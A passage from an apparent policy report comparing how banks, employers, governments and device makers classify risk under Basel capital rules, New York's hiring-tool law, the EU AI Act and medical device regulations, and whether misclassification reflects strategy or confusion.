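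The two research teams also drew opposite predictions from the shape of the formula. Behn and colleagues expected the largest bias for safe borrowers, where a small cut in the estimated probability of default saves the most capital, and found it there. Plosser and Santos expected thinly capitalised banks to understate the probability of default most for risky borrowers, where saving the same amount takes a larger cut, and they found that. Because the same curve can explain opposite patterns, this test is less convincing than the others.

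Some disagreement between banks is surely honest. An earlier Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks found large differences in the default probabilities they estimated for shared loans, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues link such disagreement to credit models and private information as well as to incentives.

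The Basel Committee had 32 large banks assess the same borrowers for *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013). The banks largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but disagreed on how risky they were. These differences could move an outlying bank's capital ratio from 10% to 8% or 12%, although most banks were closer together. The Committee also compared more than 100 banks' actual portfolios and found that most of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in the assets the banks held, as the rules intended.

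The exercise removed differences in assets but could not reveal banks' motives, and the chosen borrowers defaulted too rarely to show which bank was right. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) covered loans to households and small firms, which default more often. Average PDs across 35 banks were reasonably close to actual default rates, but individual banks' estimates were much further off, partly because of local conditions. Some other model inputs had no empirical support. Regular defaults seem to keep estimates closer to reality than advance approval does.

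### Before and after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche studied a wider group of 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. They measured each bank's risk-weighted assets as a share of its total assets, before and after supervisors let it use its own models. On average this share fell from 51.5% to 48.6%, which raised the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

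Some decline was expected, because the Committee had meant the model-based approach to require slightly less capital. Mariathasan and Merrouche considered whether banks had moved into safer assets, the models measured risk more accurately, the models were wrong by accident, or the banks had chosen their assumptions to save capital. The decline was concentrated among banks with little capital. It was smaller in countries with strict external auditing and larger where supervisors oversaw many banks that used models, whereas accidental errors should not vary with how closely banks are monitored.

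They also examined banks that collapsed or needed rescue between 2007 and 2010. Beforehand, reported risk rose at banks that used fixed weights, as one would expect. It did not rise at banks that used their own models, and it fell at those that were also short of capital.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for types of loan in detail, their sample shrank to 148 observations. The average effect of approval was no longer significant once they also controlled for the year. They found that thinly capitalised banks did not have more bad loans after approval, which would suggest that the banks' models worked, but they concede that these banks may be slower to label a loan as bad.

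Supervisors can also inspect banks' models directly. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began a review in 2016 and carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings, about a third of them with a material impact, but let the banks keep using models, in some cases with conditions. According to the ECB, the corrections raised risk-weighted assets for the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the basic 8% requirement, that increase requires about €22 billion more capital.

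Random mistakes would have roughly cancelled out, so a net increase of 12% suggests that the errors tended to favour the banks. The increase does not prove that the banks intended this, because inspectors look harder for risk that is too low than for risk that is too high, and supervisors often demand a safety margin where data are scarce. The review also shows that a serious check can take a long time. It lasted five years, even though supervisors had already approved the banks' models.

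### The banks' reply

In 2016, the Basel Committee proposed restricting banks' use of internal models. The Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2016), the banks' global trade association, agreed that risk weights varied too much between banks and that portfolios with few defaults were hard to model. But it objected that the standardised approach puts companies into a handful of classes, which overstates the risk of the best borrowers and understates that of the worst. It added that capital requirements affect how a bank prices loans and pays its staff, so a blunt rule distorts decisions throughout the bank. It also pointed out that Basel I had been simple too, and had encouraged the wrong lending before the crisis.

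That is a fair account of Basel I. The IIF is only partly right about rare defaults. A lack of defaults does indicate low risk, and the German loans with the lowest risk estimates did default least often. But they defaulted about nine times as often as the banks had estimated, which is a large error even for relatively safe loans.

The IIF's most interesting proposal, for loans to banks and insurers, was that each bank would use its model only to assign borrowers to a wide range of risk classes, and the regulator would set the weight for each class. This fits the Committee's finding that banks agreed more on how borrowers ranked than on how risky they were. But the classes would have boundaries like those in the Canadian questionnaire, and banks would have a reason to move borrowers just across them into a lower-risk class.

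Some critics would go further and have supervisors build the models. Behn and colleagues think this would reduce the bias but probably not eliminate it, because banks would adapt their lending to the risks the models missed. They compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

### Why honest reporting may need a crude rule

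*Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (Blum, 2008) explains why a regulator who wants risk-sensitive rules might still need a rule that ignores risk. The argument builds on the earlier condition that a bank gains by cheating when the saving exceeds the expected penalty. A bank that understates its risk also holds less capital, so it has less to lose. If the bank fails, its owners do not have to pay its remaining debts, and a supervisor cannot collect a fine from a bank that has no money.

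Suppose a bank with 100 of assets should hold 8 of capital, but could hold only 2 by falsely reporting low risk. If capital costs 10% a year more than borrowed money, the lie saves 0.6. The supervisor catches one liar in five and would fine it 10, but can take only the bank's capital. The expected penalty is therefore 20% of 2, or 0.4, so the bank gains by lying. Now add a rule that every bank must hold at least 5, whatever risk it reports. Lying can then cut the bank's capital by at most 3, which saves 0.3, while the expected penalty rises to 20% of 5, or 1.0. The bank now does better by reporting its risk truthfully, even though the supervisor is no better at catching liars.

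This crude rule is the leverage ratio. In Blum's model, it supplements risk weights by making the reported risks believable. Mariathasan and Merrouche tested the same theory's prediction that banks will understate risk most when they have little capital and weak supervisors, and their results agree with it.

Basel III, the reform that followed the financial crisis, introduced a leverage ratio, under which a bank must hold core capital worth at least 3% of its total exposures, without risk weighting. The €10 million loan therefore needs at least €300,000 of core capital, even if the bank's model assigns it almost no risk. The ordinary minimum for core capital is 6% of risk-weighted assets, so the leverage ratio requires more capital than the ordinary minimum once a bank's average risk weight falls below 50%. The Cato Institute argues that banks dislike the leverage ratio because it is harder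 to game than risk-based rules.

The leverage ratio has the same weakness as Basel I. A bank at the 3% limit needs as much capital for a safe government bond as for a loan to a struggling retailer, and the loan earns more. Regulators therefore keep risk weights alongside it, so a bank that moves into riskier assets eventually reaches the risk-weighted limit.

### The 72.5% floor

In December 2017, the Basel Committee added an output floor to Basel III. A bank with its own models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets under the standardised approach, and its total cannot fall below 72.5% of the standardised figure. The table applies this to a bank whose loans are all like the earlier example, made to companies without an external rating that have a standardised weight of 100%:

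| PD that the bank reports | Weight from the formula | Weight after the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 0.5% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| 0.25% | 49.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.1% | 29.7% | 72.5% |

If the true PD is 1%, the bank still gains by reporting a lower one, down to about 0.55%. Reporting less than that saves nothing more. The floor therefore limits how much a bank can save by understating risk, but does little to prevent modest understatement. It also removes the reward for lending to borrowers whose true PD is below that level.

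Because the floor applies to the bank's total, it can also miss a large error in one portfolio. Suppose half of a bank's loans have a PD of 5% and a weight of 150%, and the other half have a reported PD of 0.1% and a weight of 30%. The average weight is 90%, well above the floor, even if the bank has badly understated the risk of the second half. The Committee partly addressed this by setting minimum inputs, such as a PD of 0.05% for companies, and by no longer allowing the advanced version for loans to the largest companies.

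The IIF complained in 2016 that adding a floor to input limits and a leverage ratio would create an "excessive and intricate construct" of backstops and make banks harder to compare. The complaint about complexity is partly justified, since each bank now has to run two calculations to find out which one determines its capital requirement.

In the European Union, the floor began at 50% in 2025, stands at 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. EU legislators also softened it for companies without an external rating, which are most companies in Europe. Until the end of 2032, a bank may count such a borrower at 65% instead of 100% in the floor calculation if it estimates the PD at 0.5% or less. For the loan in the example, the floor in 2026 would be 55% of 65%, or about 36%, well below the formula's 69.6%. Because the relief depends on the bank's own PD estimate, a bank that understates a borrower's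 risk can also lower the floor that is meant to limit the effect of such errors.

The 72.5% floor does not apply in the United States in 2026, but a stricter rule has a similar effect. Under the Collins Amendment of 2010, a large bank's capital requirement cannot fall below the level set by the generally applicable standardised rules. The example loan has a weight of 100% under those rules, so a bank bound by them cannot reduce its requirement by reporting a lower PD. In July 2023, American regulators proposed to stop large banks from using their own models for credit risk. Banks opposed the proposal, and the regulators did not adopt it in that form. Regulators have loosened the other backstop, the leverage ratio. The largest bank groups used to need a margin of two percentage points above the 3% minimum, and since April 2026 the required margin has been smaller.

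### The dispute over simple rules

Mariathasan and Merrouche cite Andrew Haldane's count of about 200,000 risk categories under Basel II. In a 2012 speech, Haldane and Vasileios Madouros, a colleague at the Bank of England, argued that this complexity had made the rules worse. They compared how well different measures predicted which of about 100 banks, each with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006, would fail or need rescue in the crisis. The simple leverage ratio was a significant predictor, and the risk-weighted capital ratio was not.

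Their explanation is that a complicated model with many parameters and too little data will fit the accidents of the past and predict the future badly, even if nobody cheats. A simple rule ignores useful information but makes fewer mistakes of this kind. Bank crises are rare, so regulators are usually short of data. *Basel RWA and rules of thumb in risk management*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, draws on Haldane to argue that regulators should replace risk weights with simple leverage limits.

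Defenders of risk-sensitive rules can reasonably reply that most countries had no leverage requirement before the crisis, so banks had little reason to manage their leverage ratio and strong reason to manage their risk-weighted one. The leverage ratio may predict failure less well once banks must meet a minimum. The German data show the same effect on a smaller scale, since the banks' PDs were accurate for the loans where the estimates did not affect capital.

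Behn and colleagues think that simpler rules with less discretion could work better. They found that German banks with their own models expanded lending by about 9% relative to the others, partly because of capital savings that actual default rates did not justify. But the approved models were also better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. Under a flat 100% weight, that distinction no longer affects capital requirements, so a lender has less reason to prefer the food producer to the property developer.

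## How organisations have classified their own AI systems

Most of the evidence on how organisations classify AI systems consists of what they have declared about their own systems, and outsiders have checked only a little of it. This is because an employer that puts its hiring software in the wrong class leaves no record that would reveal the mistake, whereas loan defaults eventually reveal that a bank has understated its risks.

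### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 provides one of the longest records of organisations classifying their own AI systems. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion has had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law is in effect a list with one entry, but whether a tool is covered depends partly on how the employer uses it. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

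Suppose two department stores buy the same program for ranking job applicants. The first gives the program's score 40% of the weight and gives an interview and a written test 30% each, so the law applies. The second gives the interview 40% and the score and the test 30% each, so the law does not apply. Each store sets its own weights, and applicants cannot see them.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

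These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or be keeping its audit secret. Some employers may have sent their notices by email or posted the audit where a student could not find it in 30 minutes. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot identify the ones that break the law.

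They also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of those 23 were surely right. One firm said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others that stopped using them. But a firm that knows it is breaking the law is unlikely to answer a researcher's email, so the replies probably make employers look more honest than they are.

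The published audits give a better hint that employers acted strategically. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects each group by the highest rate for any group. If it passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum. Of 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

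Wright and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a bad ratio on a public website could support a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. This is evidence that employers publish selectively, not that they misclassify their tools, because an employer that commissions an audit has usually accepted that the law may cover its tool. But an employer with this worry could avoid both the audit and the bad ratio by deciding that the law does not cover its tool.

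Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about how the law came to leave employers so much choice. Interviewees who knew the drafting process said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition. In the public comments, civil society groups asked the city to drop the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the condition, and the city did. Many interviewees sell audits or related advice and would gain from a wider law, but the written comments support their account.

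Some employers misapplied even the narrow definition. In several of the notices that the students found, employers told candidates that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. Both the notices and the disclaimer could reflect either legal caution or confusion about the law.

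### What happened when someone checked

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

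These employers had published something, but an employer that decides its tool is exempt leaves no audit to review, so the department would normally hear of it only through a complaint. The auditors tested the complaint process by calling the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to fix its complaint handling and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

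A demonstration would show an inspector what the software does, but not how much weight recruiters give to its output. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer claims to do with it, so that inspectors wouldn't have to judge how much managers rely on it. Both department stores would then need an audit, but so would a shop whose manager ignores the score.

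### Governments that classify their own systems

Public bodies have no profits to protect, but a stricter class costs them staff time and can delay a project. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Algemene Rekenkamer, or Netherlands Court of Audit, asked 70 central government organisations to list their AI systems and estimate each one's class under the EU's AI Act. They reported 433 systems, of which 287 were in use or under trial:

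| Class that the organisation chose | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 155 | 54% |
| Limited risk, with duties to inform users | 60 | 21% |
| High risk | 30 | 10% |
| Unknown | 42 | 15% |

In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), its vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, warned of "an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk". But the auditors did not check any of the answers, so the survey does not show whether this incentive affected them. The organisations also had little to gain yet from reporting a low risk, because the duties for high-risk systems had not begun. They reported no risk assessment for a third of the systems that they themselves called high-risk, which suggests that they were not trying to look good.

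There is much better evidence that organisations are confused about classification. One organisation had put its simple systems in the minimal-risk class and its advanced image and text processing in the limited-risk class, but expected to change some of these once it assessed them properly. It was classifying systems by their technology, although the Act's classes depend mostly on how a system is used.

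Three organisations reported systems for comparing fingerprints. One classified its system as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. As the auditors point out, the organisations may use the systems for different purposes, and Annex III treats identifying an unknown person differently from confirming that someone is who they claim to be. The number of wrong classifications can't be determined without knowing how each system is used.

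Some systems may have been classified as higher risk than the Act requires. One system on the high-risk list detects and responds to digital security threats. Under the Act's introductory recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, so this system may belong in a lower class unless another entry covers it. Another system on the list transcribes and translates interviews in migration cases for legal translators, and might qualify for the exception for preparatory tasks. An organisation trying to avoid duties would not have listed either system as high-risk.

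Organisations may misclassify software from outside suppliers without noticing. They classified 17 of the 115 systems they had built themselves (15%) as high-risk, but only 13 of the other 172 (8%). The bought systems may be less risky, but one organisation said in an interview that it worried about buying AI without knowing it, since suppliers increasingly build it into ordinary software. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports a similar problem in Dutch local government. It describes bought algorithms as a blind spot, the government's guidance on algorithms as often unknown and too complex, and entries in the public register as incomplete.

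New York State's comptroller found in 2025 that the state's AI policy lets each agency decide what counts as responsible use, and that the state had no inventory of the systems in use, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that the motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition system from AI review. New York City also depends on its agencies to report their own tools, and a 2026 audit found that their risk assessments were voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

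US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories it had reviewed. A year later, the agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and marked 227 of them, about 13%, as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 the "high-impact" class, with its list of presumed uses, replaced the separate rights and safety labels. The Dutch and American shares are both close to the 10% that CEPS assumed for the AI Act, but all three figures could be too low for the same reason.

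An agency can classify a system honestly without meeting the duties that follow. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory includes Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces. Both agencies that use it, Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), declared it high-impact and already deployed, although ICE had not finished the impact assessment required before deployment. An agency that expects no penalty for ignoring the duties has no reason to lie about the class. A rise in declared high-impact uses could mean that agencies have become more candid, or only that they do not take the consequences of the classification seriously.

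### Canada's published scores

Canada's questionnaire fixes the points for each answer, but each department decides for itself whether it needs to fill in the questionnaire. The best-known dispute over such a decision concerns Chinook, a spreadsheet-based program that immigration officers use to view data from many visa applications at once and to help write refusals. The immigration department maintains that Chinook needs no assessment because it contains no AI and does not make or recommend decisions. Immigration lawyers reply that the way a program presents a file can influence what an officer decides. The government's directive covers systems that help make an administrative decision, and "help" can be read either way, much as "substantially assist" can in New York.

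In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of about 300 automated tools that Canadian federal bodies had used or tried. Departments had published only around 20 assessments by then. Most of the missing assessments are not necessarily breaches, because many of the tools do not help decide anything about a member of the public, and the directive did not apply to systems that departments had developed before April 2020. In 2018, for example, the immigration department began testing a model that sorts visa applications. It published an assessment rating the model Level II in early 2022, so applicants had no published assessment for more than three years, even if the department broke no rule.

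Most of the published assessments give Level I or II. Departments may have been cautious and automated mostly harmless tasks first. But even the worst answers about impact cannot by themselves put a system above Level II, and departments that do not know an answer are instructed to take the lowest score. The tool would therefore tend to produce low levels even if every official answered honestly.

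Economists look for gaming in scores like these by checking whether unusually many systems land just below a threshold and unusually few just above it, as would happen if officials adjusted their answers to reach a lower level. On the current scale, such clusters would appear a little below 43 and 85 points. A few dozen assessments, spread over several versions of the questionnaire, are too few to distinguish a cluster from chance. One published case is mild evidence against gaming. The procurement department's system scored 54 points before the deduction for safeguards and 46 after it. Both scores fall in Level II, so the safeguards the department claimed did not lower the system's level.

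The Canadian record is still easier to check than the New York one. The departments publish their scores, and in some cases every answer, so an applicant's lawyer who knows that a system uses medical records can look up whether officials disclosed this. That works only for systems that have an assessment, and Chinook has no published answers to dispute.

### Mistakes without a motive

Researchers can study confusion more directly by asking people to classify systems when nothing depends on the result. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) did this at a company with more than 100,000 employees. The researchers turned the AI Act's rules into an online decision tree, had two legal experts check it, and recruited 78 staff to use it. Eleven applied it to one of their own projects while being observed, and the other 67 worked alone.

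Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether another EU product law covers the system and requires an outside assessment. To answer it, an engineer must know the scope of about 20 laws and the procedures under each. The AI Act and the EU's machinery law also define "safety component" differently, so an engineer experienced with the machinery law could confidently apply the wrong definition.

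Some of the 11 observed users made mistakes that raised the system's risk class. When the tool asked whether a system was meant for a prohibited practice, they considered possible misuse instead of its intended use. Half of those who answered a follow-up questionnaire felt confident about using the tool without help. In the larger group, only six people opened an expert's contact details, so most of the 21 who had trouble cannot have contacted an expert that way.

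Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty but did not compare the results with a lawyer's classification, so some of the 46 people who reported no difficulty may have been wrong without noticing. The users also had support that a small firm might not have, although they worked without the company's compliance staff. An earlier experiment by Hanif and colleagues did test accuracy, using a draft of the Act, and found that a decision tree made people without legal training faster and more accurate.

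Specialists with more time also left many cases open. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, reviewed 106 AI systems from companies against the draft Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, and could not settle the remaining 40%. The true high-risk share in this sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety. Because it works with business, appliedAI has some interest in showing that the law is unclear, but the European Commission later needed more than 130 pages of examples to explain the same rules, which suggests that they were unclear.

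If specialists could not classify two in five of the systems, an employee who put one of those systems in the low-risk class was not necessarily cheating. A firm that wants the low-risk class can also defend that choice by truthfully saying that experts disagree.

Language models could now do some of this sorting, but there is little early evidence that they agree with people. Herdel and colleagues (2024) built a system that used a language model to suggest uses of facial recognition and classify them under the AI Act. In their user studies with 25 practitioners, participants rated 94.5% of the classifications as accurate. However, participants were judging answers the model had already given, and it is easier to accept a reasonable answer than to reach it independently. Nobody seems to have run a stricter test yet, in which several lawyers and several models would classify the same systems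 without seeing one another's answers. Such a test could also run those systems through the Canadian questionnaire, to find out whether people agree more often on points than on list entries.

### Predicted ways around the AI Act

Because the high-risk duties have not begun, most claims about how firms will avoid them are predictions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) collects predictions of "avoision", meaning conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It includes only conduct that complies with the text of the Act, defeats its purpose and would benefit the firm. A firm might try to place its system outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or move the system into a category with lighter duties.

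A firm could appoint a nominal human reviewer, present its software as a source of advice that the reviewer is free to ignore, and argue that software which needs a person to act has no autonomy and so is not an AI system under the Act. Yew and colleagues object that people tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so the danger would remain. The argument could work in practice if nobody challenged it in court, but it looks legally weak, because the Act's definition explicitly covers systems that generate recommendations. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human approval also does not take a listed use out of the high-risk class.

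Relabelling a system costs a company even less. It might sell software for marking exams as a general-purpose model that can also mark exams, because general-purpose models have fewer duties than high-risk systems. It might write a narrow statement of purpose, as with the recruitment tool whose manual describes it as a way of sorting files. Or it might add a layer of ordinary fixed rules on top of the AI and claim that the whole product is traditional software. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing", after the better-known practice of selling ordinary software as AI.

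They acknowledge that there is little documentation so far of firms doing any of this in response to the Act, and they rely on older cases from other fields. Chrysler, for example, designed a small car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which were less demanding for trucks. Such cases make the predictions believable but don't show how common the behaviour will be.

The New York notices in which employers told candidates that they did not rely solely on their tools are close to an example of the nominal reviewer. Yew and colleagues also point to Workday, whose software many employers use for recruitment. Workday has promoted model AI policies that would cover a system only if it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision, which very little recruitment software would be. A company that gets such a word into a law can then classify its systems correctly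 and still avoid the rules, so a regulator that looks only for false classifications would miss this kind of avoidance.

### Could anyone tell strategy from confusion?

The German bank study succeeded because it could compare ratings of the same borrower by banks with capital at stake and banks without. None of the AI records allows that comparison yet. People who are honestly confused should make mistakes in both directions, and they seem to have done so in the Dutch survey and the company study, where they had little or nothing to gain from a low class. Those results are weak evidence of how the same organisations will behave once a high class costs them money.

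Repeating the Dutch survey could help show whether organisations classify their AI systems strategically. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that from December 2027 certain organisations will have to carry out a test before they start using high-risk AI. If the auditors repeated their survey in 2028 and found that the high-risk share had fallen from 10% to 4%, better knowledge of the rules could explain some of the fall. But if the share fell mainly for systems that the new test would cover, and much less for older systems that do not yet have to comply, strategic classification would be the likelier explanation.

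New York's case is closer to that of the shared borrower, because many employers lease the same hiring software from the same vendor. An inspector with the vendor's customer list could see which of them declare it. Differences alone would not prove that any employer had misclassified the software, since the law makes coverage depend on how much weight each employer gives the score. But if employers with worse impact ratios were more likely to call the same program exempt, confusion would be an unlikely explanation. The city would need the power to demand customer lists, and according to Wright and colleagues, the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively.

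The records don't strongly favour either lists or scores. The worst failures came before any list or score was applied, when an employer or a department decided that the law did not cover its tool. Schnitzer and colleagues' results slightly favour named uses, because the most frequent specific complaint was about the cross-reference to other product laws, not about recognising a use in Annex III. But their participants worked for an industrial company, which probably sells far more machinery and building equipment than exam software, so the cross-reference was also the part that mattered most to them.

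The best feature of Canada's system is that the answers are published, and a law based on a fixed list could require the same. New York could ask every employer that advertises a job in the city to state publicly whether any software scores or ranks the applicants. An employer that thinks the law does not apply would also state which part of the definition the tool fails to meet. This would take a few minutes for each tool, and the 23 firms that told Wright and colleagues the law did not apply to them had already reached that conclusion. A false public statement would give the city something to investigate.

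## Medical devices: how software came to be placed in the wrong class

New York City can't easily find out which employers have wrongly exempted their hiring software. Medical device regulators, by contrast, have kept classification records for decades, and courts and auditors have re-examined some of them. The United States and the European Union also use differently designed systems to classify many of the same products, so the results can be compared product by product.

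### The American list and clearance by resemblance

On the FDA's list of device types, tongue depressors are in class I, powered bone drills in class II and pacemakers in class III. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, for which the maker usually has to supply clinical data. Most class II devices need only a "510(k)" notification, named after a section of the law, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes how an FDA reviewer decides this:

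1. If the new device has a different intended use from the predicate, it is not equivalent.
2. If it has the same use and the same technology, the reviewer goes straight to step four.
3. If the technology differs in a way that raises new types of safety or effectiveness questions, the device is not equivalent.
4. Otherwise, the device is equivalent if its description or test data show that it matches the predicate.

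The 510(k) route is much cheaper than premarket approval. In 2005, the FDA spent an average of about $18,200 reviewing a 510(k) notification and about $870,000 reviewing an application for premarket approval. In 2009, it charged the maker $3,693 for the first and $200,725 for the second. Between October 2002 and September 2007, it cleared 90% of the 13,199 notifications for class I and class II devices.

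Resemblance lets the FDA deal with thousands of new models without writing a list entry for each. But a predicate may itself have reached the market by resembling an older device. GAO points out that in 2008 a maker could compare its device with the twentieth version of a type that dated from before 1976. Suppose that each version of a diagnostic device detects one percentage point fewer cancers than its predecessor, a difference too small to show up in a test on a few hundred patients. After 20 such steps, the newest device detects 20 points fewer than the original, even though each comparison was sound.

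### Europe's ordered rules and Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers classify a device by working through a set of general rules rather than looking up a named type, and if several rules fit, the highest class applies. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a paper by COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging and health software companies, gives some examples. Software that drives a surgical robot is in the same class as the robot, and a contraception app is in class IIb under a rule of its own.

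Most other medical software falls under Rule 11. Bristows' *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11*, an analysis by a British law firm, divides the rule into three parts:

1. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it may cause death or irreversible deterioration.
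2. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger.
3. All other software is in class I.

The EU's official guidance interprets the first part by fitting its classes into the IMDRF's two-factor table for medical software:

| Patient's condition | Software informs clinical management | Software drives clinical management | Software treats or diagnoses |
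|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |

The IMDRF's table puts three of these nine cases at its lowest level: software that informs decisions about a non-serious condition, software that drives such decisions, and software that informs decisions about a serious condition. But Rule 11 puts all three in class IIa. An app that tells people with hay fever when to consider an antihistamine is therefore in the same EU class as one that informs doctors about patients in intensive care. Bristows found only a few examples of software that stays in class I, such as an app that helps couples conceive and another that helps people with a communication disorder.

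### One skin app under three designs

Consider an app that deals with photographs of moles and other skin lesions. The company could sell it in three versions. The first version sends the photographs and a questionnaire to a dermatologist, who does all the judging. The second scores each lesion for a doctor, who examines the patient and decides. The third tells the patient directly whether the lesion is likely to be cancer. The likely classes are:

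| Version | US list | EU Rule 11 | IMDRF table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends photographs to a dermatologist | Probably not a device | At least IIa | II at most |
| Scores lesions for a doctor | II | IIb or III | III |
| Tells the patient the result | III, unless the FDA agrees to a lower class | III | IV |

The American answers depend on which devices the FDA has already authorised. In 2011, it approved MelaFind, an optical device that helped dermatologists judge suspicious moles, as a class III device. In January 2024, it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device with a similar purpose for family doctors, and created a class II type for it. The second version of the app could use DermaSensor as its predicate. But DermaSensor analyses scattered light instead of photographs, so at step three the reviewer would have to decide whether photographs raise new questions, for example about poor lighting.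 The third version has a different intended use because no doctor is involved, so it would fail at step one and start in class III, as new kinds of device do by default.

In the EU, the class depends mainly on the worst harm that could result. A missed melanoma can kill, so a literal reading of Rule 11 puts the second version in class III. The official guidance suggests class IIb, because the software only drives the doctor's decision. Even a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary operation, which is enough for class IIb.

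The third version closely matches an example of level IV in the IMDRF's 2014 document, software that analyses a skin lesion to decide whether it is malignant. All three designs treat this most dangerous version as high-risk. They differ most on the simplest version, which could be free of device regulation in the United States but need an outside assessment in the European Union.

The same differences have affected a real product, DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics. It assesses images of skin lesions and can rule out cancer without a doctor's review. When DERM obtained a class III certificate in the EU in 2025, it was a class IIa device in Britain, which still uses rules derived from older EU law.

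### The class that nobody checks

In the EU, a maker of class I software certifies its own product. A maker of software in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess devices before sale. The classes above IIa bring more frequent checks and reports, and class III usually requires a clinical investigation, but only the step from class I to class IIa determines whether an outsider looks at the product. Much of the cost therefore comes at this step, and with it much of the reward for cheating.

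The AI Act gives firms another reason to keep diagnostic AI in class I. Its product route treats a device as high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment, so a firm whose software stays in class I avoids both that assessment and the Act's high-risk duties.

Before 2021, most stand-alone software fell into class I under a catch-all clause in the old EU directive, even if it could significantly affect people's health, as Bristows explains. Makers therefore often did not have to bend the rules to stay in that class. Babylon Health, a British company that offered video appointments through the National Health Service, registered its symptom-checking chatbot as a class I device. From 2017, David Watkins, a cancer specialist, posted examples of what he considered dangerous advice from the chatbot. In one, it suggested a heart attack as a possible cause of a man's chest pain, but a panic attack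 to a woman with the same symptoms.

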